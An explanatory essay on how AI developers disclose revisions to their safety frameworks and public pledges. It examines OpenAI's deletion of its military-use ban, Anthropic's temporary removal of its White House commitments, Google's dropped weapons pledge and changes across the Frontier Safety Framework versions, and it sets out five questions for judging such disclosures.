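# How AI developers disclose changes to their safety policies

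## What safety frameworks are and how their changes are recorded

An AI safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks, and what it will do if the tests find them. Typical risks are that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon or carry out serious cyberattacks itself. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily, and they still write, approve and revise them themselves.

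Most frameworks use if-then rules. If a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold, the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology once it can meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known biological threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, compares twelve published frameworks. Nine contain capability thresholds, eight give conditions for halting development, and all twelve include a passage on how the developer will update the framework.

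Anthropic (2023) published the first framework on September 19, 2023. It credited the idea behind it to the researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, now called METR. According to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the government was encouraging companies at the time to publish their safety policies before the AI summit it hosted that November. OpenAI (2023) followed with a beta version on December 18, and Google DeepMind (2024) with version 1.0 on May 17, 2024.

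Four days later, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, listed six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

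The Seoul signatories also promised that if their approach evolved, they would provide "transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". This promise commits a company to publish an update and give its reasons, but does not specify whether the company must list every change or keep the old text online.

Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later built on the frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Some of the resulting rules cover how developers publish changes. Several developers now address legal requirements in a separate compliance framework, as OpenAI (2026) did in May 2026. The voluntary frameworks have grown too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published and updated fuller frameworks as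 legal deadlines approached.

### Why the texts keep changing

Anthropic and OpenAI both call their frameworks "living documents", mainly because the frameworks contain rules for models that nobody has built yet. In 2023, Anthropic compared the work to "building the airplane while flying it". It defined safeguards for its current models and for the next level of risk, and promised to define the level after that by the time it reached that next level. Its announcement described the commitments as "our current best guess". OpenAI called its own risk levels speculative, and Google DeepMind called its first framework "exploratory" and expected it to "evolve substantially".

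Safety frameworks change over time. Anthropic's had reached its ninth version by July 2026, and five of the nine versions date from that year. Some revisions are ordinary repairs. After version 3.0 came out, readers pointed out that one threshold, which concerned AI doubling the rate of AI progress, could mean either faster progress overall or more productive researchers. Anthropic reworded it in version 3.1 to specify faster progress overall. A framework that never changed would probably end up with rules for the wrong tests, so frequent revision isn't a bad sign in itself. But the freedom to revise also lets a developer drop a rule once it becomes inconvenient, and that kind of edit can look like a repair without a close reading.

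Developers' promises about reviewing their safety frameworks and reporting changes vary widely. Among the update clauses METR collected, only Anthropic's includes a promise to log the differences between versions. OpenAI commits to reviewing its framework at least once a year. Microsoft says it will publish updates when it adopts them, "where appropriate".

### What goes into a change record

A version history is a list of a document's dated versions, with the old texts still available. Google DeepMind keeps a bare one on its website, with four versions from May 2024 to April 2026. Outsiders can also keep one. METR's *Published company policies* has all nine versions of Anthropic's policy.

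A changelog is a developer's own list of what it changed between two versions, and it can be very short. The log on the UK government's web page for the Seoul commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has only two entries. The first records the page's publication, and the second records the addition of more organisations but does not list their names.

A redline is a copy of the new text with every insertion and deletion marked against the old one.

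The stated rationale is the reason a developer gives in public for a change. Developers often put it in the changelog, but either can appear without the other. In July 2026 Anthropic noted on its website that it would now share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, instead of with all staff who hold regular clearance. The website entry gives no reason for the change. Anthropic explained in the changelog at the back of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it considers some of the information sensitive enough to need tighter internal limits, especially as the company grows.

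To see how these pieces differ, suppose a developer edits one sentence of its framework. The redline below shows deletions struck through and insertions in bold.

| Item | Wording |
|---|---|
| Old text | An outside evaluator will review our test results before we release a new model. |
| New text | Two outside evaluators will review our test results within 90 days after we release a new model. |
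| Redline | ~~An~~ **Two** outside ~~evaluator~~ **evaluators** will review our test results ~~before~~ **within 90 days after** we release a new model. |
| Accurate changelog entry | Outside review now takes place up to 90 days after a model's release instead of before it. We also raised the number of outside evaluators from one to two. |
| True entry that hides the loosening | We now require two outside evaluators instead of one, and we have set a 90-day deadline for their review. |

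The last entry accurately describes two changes, and both sound like improvements. Under the new rule, however, the public could use a model for three months before anyone outside the company had looked at its tests. A reader who had only that entry would conclude that the rule had become stricter. The redline shows that it was loosened, because the word "before" is struck out.

Redlines show changes in wording, but readers have to work out how the meaning changed. Suppose the developer had left the sentence alone but changed the glossary so that "outside evaluator" included a consultant on its payroll. The sentence would be unmarked, and readers would have to notice the glossary edit and figure out where it applied. When a developer rewrites the whole document, nearly every line is marked, and readers have to rely on the developer's own summary. A good record therefore needs both a redline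 and a changelog, and the changelog matters more for larger revisions.

### Why outsiders need the old text

The record of changes matters most when someone asks whether a company kept its word. They need to know which promise was in force when the company released a given model, and the current version of a framework alone can't show that.

In October 2024, for example, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed that it had finished its latest round of model evaluations three days later than its three-month interval allowed. The new version of the policy, published at the same time, lengthened the interval to six months. An outsider checking the disclosure independently would have needed the 2023 text, because the evaluations would not have looked late under the new version.

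OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework is a harder example. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing models it judged "high risk" if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". The two versions of the framework only partly support this. OpenAI's 2023 rule allowed it to deploy only models with a "post-mitigation score" of medium or below, meaning the score after safeguards. The old rule therefore also allowed it to deploy a model with high-risk abilities if safeguards brought the score down to medium.

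The change here was to the standard the safeguards had to meet. In 2023, they had to reduce the model's risk to "medium", a level OpenAI had defined in writing for each category of risk. From 2025, they had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This change is narrower than the news report suggests, but I wouldn't call it trivial, since much now depends on what counts as sufficient. A reader needs both texts to see it. The first standard applies to a release in 2024, and the second to a release in late 2025.

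Even the exact text of a framework can leave a company's commitments unclear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve frameworks, found many commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score only 54%, which is three times the current median. Vague wording also makes edits harder to judge. When a promise is already loose, an edit may only replace "will" with "aim to", and a short summary could easily leave that out.

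### Five questions about a change

A developer can fully disclose a harmful change or make a sensible one hard to find, so it makes sense to judge the disclosure separately from the change. Five questions cover most of what an outsider would want to know.

1. Did the developer announce the change, or did someone else find it? A blog post or a changelog entry is enough, as long as readers can learn of the change without comparing the texts themselves. If the developer neither announces nor lists a change of meaning when making it, that is an unannounced change. Such changes tend to surface because of a tracker, an outside person or group that saves copies of these documents and compares them. There are halfway cases. Google DeepMind posted version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026 without a press release, the only update it has handled that way, according to the newsletter analysis *Google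 DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

2. Does the list cover every change of meaning? Corrected typos don't count. In the invented example, the flattering entry fails here, because it leaves out the move from before release to after it.

3. Can a reader get the old text and compare it with the new one? A redline is the most convenient form. An old version that is still online will also do, since anyone can run two texts through a program that shows the differences. If the developer simply overwrites a web page, readers have to hope that an archive saved a copy.

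4. Does the stated reason explain this particular change? For the invented edit, "evaluators are scarce, and waiting for them delayed our releases" would be a real explanation. People could dispute it, which is part of its value. "We are refining our approach as models advance" would fit any edit whatsoever. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company describes its revision as bringing "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most", a phrase that would suit the removal of a risk category as well as the addition of one.

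5. Did notice come before or after the change took effect? Advance notice lets critics object while the old rule still holds. Anthropic has loosened its own promise on this point. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the company undertook to update the public text "before any changes take effect". In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, the wording became "prior to or on its effective date", so publication on the day itself is now enough. A redline would have made that edit easy to spot, but on its version page Anthropic lists 3.0 without one.

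## Text removed from web pages: OpenAI's military-use ban and Anthropic's White House commitments

Developers also make commitments outside their safety frameworks, on web pages such as usage policies and transparency pages. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a company's models, and a transparency page lists the pledges a company has signed and what it does to meet them. These pages usually have no version numbers. When a company edits one, the new text replaces the old at the same address, so later readers can't see that a sentence is missing. OpenAI removed text this way in January 2024, and Anthropic did so about a year later. In both cases, someone outside the company told the public which words had been removed.

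### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm", with examples including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". That day, OpenAI published a rewritten policy that banned using its service to "harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. The words "military and warfare" no longer appeared. The Decoder published screenshots of both versions.

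The new rule is narrower. On a plain reading, the old policy ruled out all military work, including the many tasks that injure nobody directly, such as writing software and processing procurement orders. The new one rules out only what counts as harm or as developing or using weapons. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the shift from "military and warfare" to "weapons" left room for OpenAI to support military operations as long as it stayed away from weapons development, narrowly defined.

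Suchman was commenting for The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024), which broke the story on Friday, January 12, two days after the edit. The article doesn't explain how The Intercept spotted the change, but the outlet had been following the clause since at least 2023, when it reported that OpenAI was unwilling to say whether it would enforce the ban. At the time, the Pentagon and US intelligence agencies were showing more interest in OpenAI's tools. Palazzolo wrote in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, a column for The Information, that hardly anyone else had noticed the edit before that Friday.

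OpenAI had rewritten and rearranged most of the page, so even people who follow such documents closely could miss the removal of the military ban. Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to the terms of online services, has a memo on the edit. In *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, Bai (2024) described three new lists of prohibitions and wrote that the "universal" list integrated OpenAI's existing restrictions. The memo mentions a new rule against profanity in the names of custom chatbots, but not the military ban.

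In a notice at the top of its *Usage policies*, OpenAI told readers that it had updated the policy "to be more readable" and had added guidance for particular services. The page's changelog, preserved in a later copy, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), has this entry for January 10, 2024: "We've updated our Usage Policies to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance." Both descriptions correctly mention the added guidance, but a customer who read them would not have learned that OpenAI had lifted a ban.

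OpenAI had been more direct in the past. In November 2022, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2023), it told developers that it would "no longer require you to register your applications" and would monitor for violations instead. That change also loosened the rules, but OpenAI stated which requirement it was dropping and what would replace it. Its entries since 2024 have been vaguer. In January 2025 it recorded an update "to clarify prohibitions under applicable laws", and in October 2025 it recorded another to create a "universal set of policies" across its products.

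OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first told The Intercept that the company changed the policy because it wanted principles that people could easily remember and apply, especially now that everyday users could build their own chatbots. Felix described "Don't harm others" as broad but easy to grasp, and declined to say whether it covered all military use. In a later email, which The Intercept added to its article on January 16, Felix wrote that OpenAI wanted to pursue certain "national security use cases that align with our mission", and mentioned a plan to build cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Felix said the goal of the update was "to provide clarity and the ability to have these discussions".

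Only the second reason explains the deletion. OpenAI could have made the page more readable without removing three words from a list of examples. But a project with DARPA was hard to reconcile with a ban on military use, so OpenAI had a reason to narrow the ban. One can dispute that reason. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that language models are too inaccurate and biased for use in war, and that the new text put legality ahead of safety. But nobody could dispute OpenAI's reason on January 10, because the company hadn't yet given it.

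OpenAI's argument that the edit made its policy clearer has slightly more merit than critics allowed. The old ban was clearly worded, but OpenAI wouldn't say whether it enforced it, so a military customer couldn't really know what was allowed. After the edit, a spokesperson told Business Insider (*OpenAI eases stance on the use of ChatGPT for military purposes*, 2024) that developing weapons, injuring others and destroying property remained off limits. The statement didn't make clear whether OpenAI allowed most of an army's day-to-day work.

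OpenAI has since rewritten the policy again. In a 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025), the newest changelog entry dates from October 29, 2025. This version prohibits customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas "without human review". These areas include national security, housing, credit and law enforcement. The rule would make little sense if OpenAI still barred all national security work, so the company now sets conditions on a kind of use it once appeared to forbid. ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial tracker, captured a further edit to the page on May 23, 2026, but shows the sentence-by-sentence comparison only to subscribers, who pay at least $19 a month.

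### Anthropic's White House commitments

In July 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration had proposed. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company attack new models to find flaws, to share information about risks, to guard unreleased models against theft, and to reward people who report vulnerabilities. They also promised to help users recognize AI-generated images and sound, publish reports on what their models can and can't do, study harms such as discrimination, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. No law enforces the commitments, but the companies intended them to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

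By November 2024 Anthropic had a web page for tracking promises like these. MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* counted 72 promises from the previous 16 months. Anthropic later renamed the page the Transparency Hub.

Around the last week of February 2025, Anthropic removed the White House commitments from the hub without notice. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that monitors AI companies' web pages for edits, noticed the removal and posted about it on X, and TechCrunch reported it on March 5. According to All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments*, which retells TechCrunch's report, the removed pledges included one on sharing information about AI risks with industry and governments and one on research into bias and discrimination. In the White House document, these two pledges begin "Work toward information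 sharing among companies and governments" and "Prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems".

The timing of the removal suggests a political motive, but Anthropic's handling of a second pledge counts against it. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January and told federal agencies to promote AI "free from ideological bias", and Google had taken a pledge about weapons off its website only weeks before. A company seeking government contracts might not have wanted to advertise research into discrimination that winter. However, Anthropic left up another Biden-era pledge, on AI-generated sexual images, which also had the White House's name on it. It would probably have removed both if it had been trying to erase its ties to the previous administration.

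Anthropic didn't answer TechCrunch's first request for comment. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied to The Midas Project on X that the edit wasn't "a change in substance", that it had caused some confusion, and that the company was "working on a fix" and still followed the commitments. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) took this to mean that the removal was unintentional, but Clark doesn't say so in the words it quotes. A few hours after TechCrunch published its story, Anthropic sent a statement saying that it remained committed to the Biden-era commitments and that its work on them was still visible in the hub. It said it would "add a section directly citing where our progress aligns" to prevent further confusion.

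Neither reply explains why Anthropic took the text down. What Clark wrote is consistent with either a mistake during a redesign or a deliberate decision to stop displaying the pledge while continuing to honor it.

### What Anthropic put back

Anthropic restored the commitments to the hub within about six months, and perhaps much sooner. Its archived copy of the hub as it stood on August 28, 2025, ends with a list of eight sets of voluntary commitments, the fourth of which is "White House's Voluntary Commitments for Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI" (Anthropic, 2025).

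It's less clear that Anthropic added the section it had promised. The hub already showed which pledges each practice serves, in a line of "Related Commitments" under the practice. In the archived copy, several of these lines include the Seoul commitments, for example, and one includes the White House's pledge on sexual images, but none includes the 2023 White House commitments. Anthropic restored those only to the closing list. The archived copy is a PDF that shows just the titles in that list, so the title may have opened into a fuller summary on the live page.

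Anthropic (2024), an older archived copy of the page stamped "Last updated Nov 19, 2024", also lists the White House commitments at the end, but it doesn't show when Anthropic restored them. The copy describes the Anthropic Economic Index, a research project that Anthropic launched in February 2025, so Anthropic had edited the page without changing the date. A date stamp on a page like this is therefore weak evidence of when the text last changed. The copy could come from the short period between the project's launch and the deletion, or from some time after Anthropic restored the commitments.

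Anthropic (2026) now offers archived copies of the hub for each half-year since January 2025, which is an improvement on a page whose old versions are overwritten. But half-yearly copies can miss a deletion made in February and reversed in the spring. Both of the older copies include the White House commitments, so a reader who relied on them would not learn that the text had been missing. In the July 2026 version of the hub, the "Related Commitments" lines name newer pledges such as the Trusted Tech Alliance, but not the White House commitments. This doesn't show that Anthropic has dropped them, because the lines didn't name them in August 2025 either, when they were certainly on the list.

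Other records depend on the hub. In April 2025, about six weeks after the episode, Anthropic reported on its practices under a G7 scheme that the OECD runs. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers a question about how the company classifies risks by referring readers to the voluntary-commitments part of the hub. If Anthropic edits that part, its answer to the OECD changes too, but the report is still dated April.

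### The five questions

| Question | OpenAI, January 2024 | Anthropic, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer announce the change? | It announced a rewrite, but not the end of the ban. The Intercept reported that. | No. The Midas Project found it. |
| Does the list cover every change of meaning? | No. The changelog mentions clarity and added guidance. | Anthropic published no list. |
| Can readers get the old text and compare? | Yes, from outsiders' copies and screenshots. | The pledge itself is in the White House's archives. Anthropic's half-yearly copies of the hub don't show the gap. |
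| Does the stated reason explain the change? | Not on the day. The reason OpenAI gave within the following week does. | No. Anthropic denied a change of substance and gave no reason for the edit. |
| Did notice come first? | No. The changelog entry has the same date as the new policy. | No. |

OpenAI does somewhat better here because it at least told readers to look at the policy again, though how much credit it deserves for that is debatable. A notice about readability may well persuade a busy customer that there is nothing to check, which would hide the change more effectively than saying nothing.

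Removing text counts as an unannounced policy change only if it changes what the policy means. OpenAI's deletion clearly did, because it loosened the company's rule on military use. Anthropic maintains that its deletion changed nothing, because the company was still bound by its White House commitments.

### What a deletion means

Taken literally, Anthropic's defence is sound. The company and others made the commitments in July 2023, in a document that the White House published. The hub only kept a record of them, so removing the text did not end Anthropic's obligation. Under the document's terms, the commitments last until regulation on the same issues takes over. As The Midas Project pointed out, the document contains no time limit and no condition about who is president.

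The same defence wouldn't work for OpenAI, because its usage policy is itself the rule that customers agree to follow by using the service. Once OpenAI had deleted the military ban, no other document kept the ban in force. So when a commitment disappears from a web page, a reader should first check whether it exists anywhere else, because if it doesn't, the deletion has ended it.

The deletion matters even if the commitment does exist elsewhere. Anthropic told TechCrunch that its work on the White House commitments remained visible in the hub, and the archived copies support this. Each of the eight commitments has some counterpart there, from bug bounties to research on discriminatory outputs. But these passages only describe what Anthropic currently does. If the company closed its bug bounty program and updated the sentence about it, the hub would still be accurate. Only the pledge commits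 the company to something it could fail to do.

Readers also need the details in the pledge to judge whether Anthropic has kept it. In August 2025 Anthropic wrote in the hub that Claude could produce speech and that the company was still exploring watermarks. Readers can't tell from the hub alone whether unmarked speech breaks the pledge. The White House text covers AI-generated audio but exempts the default voices of AI assistants, so Claude's unmarked speech probably doesn't break it.

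The end date is another problem, because the document doesn't specify who decides when regulation covers "substantially the same issues". California and the EU now regulate some of these issues, so a company could privately conclude that its 2023 commitments had lapsed and remove them from its website. To an outsider, this would look the same as losing the text by accident in a redesign.

How much a deletion should worry a reader therefore depends on how often companies delete promises they still intend to keep. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 companies each have a pledge online and 100 of them decide to abandon it. Half of those 100 take the text down, which makes 50 deletions. Of the 900 companies that mean to keep their pledge, 5% lose the text in a redesign, which adds 45 more. The chance that a company has abandoned its pledge is then one in ten before a reader sees a deletion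 and 50 in 95, or a little over half, afterward. If redesigns instead remove the text at 20% of the 900 companies, they add 180 deletions, and the chance after a deletion drops to 50 in 230, or about 22%. In both cases the deletion is evidence that the company has abandoned its pledge, but it falls well short of proof. Outsiders rarely know which rate is closer to the truth, but the company knows why it removed the text.

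Even a short explanation is therefore very useful. Anthropic's statement resolved the uncertainty by confirming, under a new president, that the company still considered itself bound by the Biden-era commitments. A sceptic could dismiss the statement because it took almost no effort to write, but it made it harder for Anthropic to argue later that the commitments had ended with the administration that proposed them. OpenAI's explanation, by contrast, confirmed that the company did want to work with the military.

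It seems fairer to treat an unexplained deletion as grounds for asking the company what it meant than to treat it as a broken promise until the company shows otherwise. Presuming a broken promise would give companies a strong reason to explain their edits, but it would also give them a reason to publish less. The Midas Project could catch Anthropic's deletion only because Anthropic had chosen to list its commitments on a public page. Asking also brought quick answers in both cases. OpenAI answered The Intercept within days of the article's publication, and Anthropic answered TechCrunch within hours.

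## Google's weapons pledge and its Frontier Safety Framework

On February 4, 2025, Google rewrote its AI Principles, a company-wide statement of what it would and wouldn't do with AI, and its laboratory Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework. Google announced both changes in one blog post. Because the company, the day and the political climate were the same, any difference in disclosure probably comes from how Google treats each document.

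### The list Google deleted

Google wrote its AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to identify military targets. More than 4,600 employees signed a petition against the contract, according to TechSpot, and Google did not renew it.

The original text, which Google still keeps online as a blog post, sets out seven objectives and then lists four areas in which Google promised not to "design or deploy" AI, under the title "AI applications we will not pursue". Google did not rule out all military work, and said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. It called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development".

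The new version, Google's *Our AI Principles*, has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It contains no list of excluded uses. Two of the four old commitments have rough counterparts in it.

| What Google would not pursue (2018) | Closest wording in the new Principles |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk, Google would proceed only if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". | Google develops AI where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". |
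| Weapons, and other technologies mainly meant to injure people or directly facilitate injury | None |
| Surveillance technologies "violating internationally accepted norms" | None |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights | Google uses "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align with those principles. |

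In 2018 Google ruled out weapons projects altogether. Under the new text, it weighs each project's benefits against its risks, so it could approve a weapons project if it judged the benefits large enough.

A small part of the weapons pledge also existed elsewhere. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in 2026, recalled in an essay for Transformer that the laboratory had publicly pledged in 2018 not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. But that pledge covers only weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The deletion seems to have ended the commitment on other weapons and on surveillance.

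### How the deletion came out

Google's blog post *Responsible AI* gave each document its own heading. The first section listed three updates to the Frontier Safety Framework. The second introduced the three new principles without comparing them to the old ones, and the post didn't mention the deleted list.

Google did give reasons for writing new Principles. It wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that governments and standards bodies had since published their own frameworks. It also described "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing their values should build AI that "supports national security". A reader who already knew that the weapons pledge had been deleted could take this as an explanation, but to anyone else it would have looked like general background.

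The press also reported the two changes separately. At 9:15 that morning, Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) covered the framework as an ordinary announced release. Bloomberg reporters discovered that the list was missing by comparing the Principles page with screenshots of the older one. *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website* (Werdmuller, 2025) noted that TechCrunch had also run the story by that evening and credited Bloomberg with spotting the change first. The Washington Post's *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) narrowed down the date of the edit by reporting that the list had still been on the page on January 30.

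When Bloomberg reporters asked for comment, a Google spokesperson sent them the blog post (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). The news agency AFP got the same answer and reported that the post "made no mention of the promises" (AFP report in Daily Sabah, 2025, *Google removes vows not to use AI for weapons, surveillance*).

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and a co-author of the post, addressed the change about ten days later. "Our values and our intent has not changed," he told Axios in *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), adding that the benefits of any such work had to "substantially outweigh the risks of harm". That may well be sincere, but outsiders can't check a project against the intentions of the people in charge, as they could against the 2018 list.

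Google kept the 2018 post online and added a note at the top, dated February 4, 2025, saying that it has "made updates to our AI Principles" and directing readers to the new page. The full old text follows, including the four exclusions. This is better than overwriting the only copy, as OpenAI had done with its usage policy a year earlier, because anyone who finds the post can compare the two versions. However, the new page has no version number, date or changelog, and it does not mention that an earlier version contained a list of exclusions.

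### Protests, and whether Google restored anything

Rights groups objected within a day. EPIC, a privacy organization, called the change a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). Citing a WIRED report, it described the replacement as vague enough to allow military weapons and surveillance. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International also condemned the change, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

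In April 2026, while Google was negotiating to supply its Gemini model for classified Pentagon work, more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse (AFP, *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*, 2026). Google signed the deal anyway, and Turner, who had spent two months trying to prevent it, wrote on X that the company had accepted it couldn't veto how the government used its models and had settled for "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He later resigned. Research engineer Sofia Liguori, who told her story to Biddle in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026), also resigned in October.

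These protests were more about contracts than wording. The 2018 text allowed much military work, so it wouldn't necessarily have blocked the deal, but it would have given the employees a specific promise to hold Google to. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner writes that Hassabis insisted the company's AI principles "haven't changed". That was true only since February 2025, when Google revised the 2018 text.

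Google has not restored the list, and in October 2026 the tracker ConductAtlas still had the 2025 wording on record. In its annual responsibility report, Google (2026) wrote only that it had updated the Principles "to reflect our latest understanding of the opportunities and risks" of AI. It did not explain why it removed the list.

### Four versions of the framework

Changes to the Frontier Safety Framework are much easier to trace than changes to the weapons pledge. Google DeepMind lists the framework's versions on its website, and every version after the first links to all the earlier ones, though none comes with a redline marking what changed.

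| Version | Announcement | Changelog in the document | Earlier versions linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 17, 2024 | Its own blog post | Not needed | None existed |
| 2.0, February 4, 2025 | Its own blog post, with three "key updates" | No list of substantive changes, but two footnotes explain changes | 1.0 |
| 3.0, September 22, 2025 | Its own blog post | None | 1.0 and 2.0 |
| 3.1, April 17, 2026 | Two paragraphs added to the 3.0 post | Six items | 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 |

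Google DeepMind announced version 3.1 by adding a short section, under its own heading, to its September 2025 post, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). It labeled the post "Updated April 17, 2026". Readers watching only for new posts could have missed the addition.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) was the first to include a real changelog. Its main entries are a new tier of lower capability thresholds, stronger security against insiders and criminal groups, and the merger of two risk areas.

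The list is good but incomplete. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind promised that the framework "will be updated at least once a year". In version 3.1, it "will be reviewed at least once a year", so a review that leads to no new text is now enough. None of the six entries covers this change, and neither does the independent analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The edit could be a routine fix for an inconsistency, because version 3.0 also stated that Google "may" update the framework after its yearly assessment, but it still changes what outsiders can expect.

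Another changelog entry is accurate but misleading to anyone who hasn't read the older versions. In it, Google reports including a description of its internal governance, which sounds like new openness. But version 2.0 had already named three councils that could review and approve the response when a model came near a dangerous threshold. Version 3.0 dropped the names, and the new description in version 3.1 doesn't restore them.

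### From "every 3 months" to "regularly"

The clearest unannounced change in version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* concerns how often the company tests its models. The framework relies on "early warning evaluations", tests meant to give warning before a model reaches a capability threshold. In version 1.0, the company was aiming to run them "every 6x in effective compute" and "for every 3 months of fine-tuning progress". Effective compute combines a model's size, training data, computing power and algorithmic improvements. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model.

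Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) omits both numbers. The company now intends to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly".

The numbers also determined how sensitive the tests had to be. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. If the company tests at every sixfold increase, it may test the model at 100 units and not again until 600, so the test at 100 must already trigger a warning. Version 1.0 stated in a footnote that a model should trigger the warning before it was within a sixfold increase, or three months of fine-tuning, of the threshold. Version 2.0 still requires a warning if a model may reach the threshold before the next round of tests, but it gives no interval, so outsiders can't work out how early the warning must come.

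They also can't tell whether the company is on schedule, because "regularly" doesn't set a deadline. Anthropic's 2024 evaluations counted as three days late only because its policy set an interval.

The change had some offsetting merits. The old numbers were only an aim, and version 2.0 added an intention to test any model that might show an exceptional jump in ability. There could also be a good reason to drop a fixed schedule, since models don't improve at a fixed pace. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) tied assessments to the first external release of each new model, which outsiders can at least date. But for the seven and a half months between the two versions, "regularly" was the main rule on timing, and Google DeepMind gave no reason for it. Its announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), covers security levels, safeguards for released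 models, and the risk that a model might deliberately undermine human control, but doesn't mention the testing interval.

It also does not mention that the rule on pausing was softened. Version 1.0 stated that if a model reached the warning level before safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" deployment or development, or add further protocols such as more precise tests. Version 2.0 stated that the response "may involve" a hold, and version 3.0 omits the sentence.

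Google DeepMind handled one removal in version 2.0 well. It dropped the "Autonomy" category, which covered the risk that people would misuse models able to acquire resources and run copies of themselves. The announcement didn't mention this, but the company disclosed it in a footnote to the framework, explaining that a new section on misalignment covers most of the advanced risk. Readers may disagree with that reasoning, but they can find it without comparing two documents.

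### The five questions

| Question | AI Principles, February 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer announce the change? | It announced new Principles but not the end of the list. Bloomberg reported that. | It announced every version, but not every change. |
| Does the list cover every change of meaning? | Google published no list of changes. | No. The 2.0 announcement omits the testing interval, and the 3.1 changelog omits the move from "updated" to "reviewed". |
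| Can readers get the old text and compare? | Yes, in the 2018 blog post. | Yes. Google links every old version but publishes no redlines. |
| Does the stated reason explain the change? | Only loosely. National security bears on weapons, less clearly on surveillance. | Often, for the changes it announced. It gave no reason for dropping the interval. |
| Did notice come first? | No. The post appeared the same day. | No. Google announced each version on the day it published it. |

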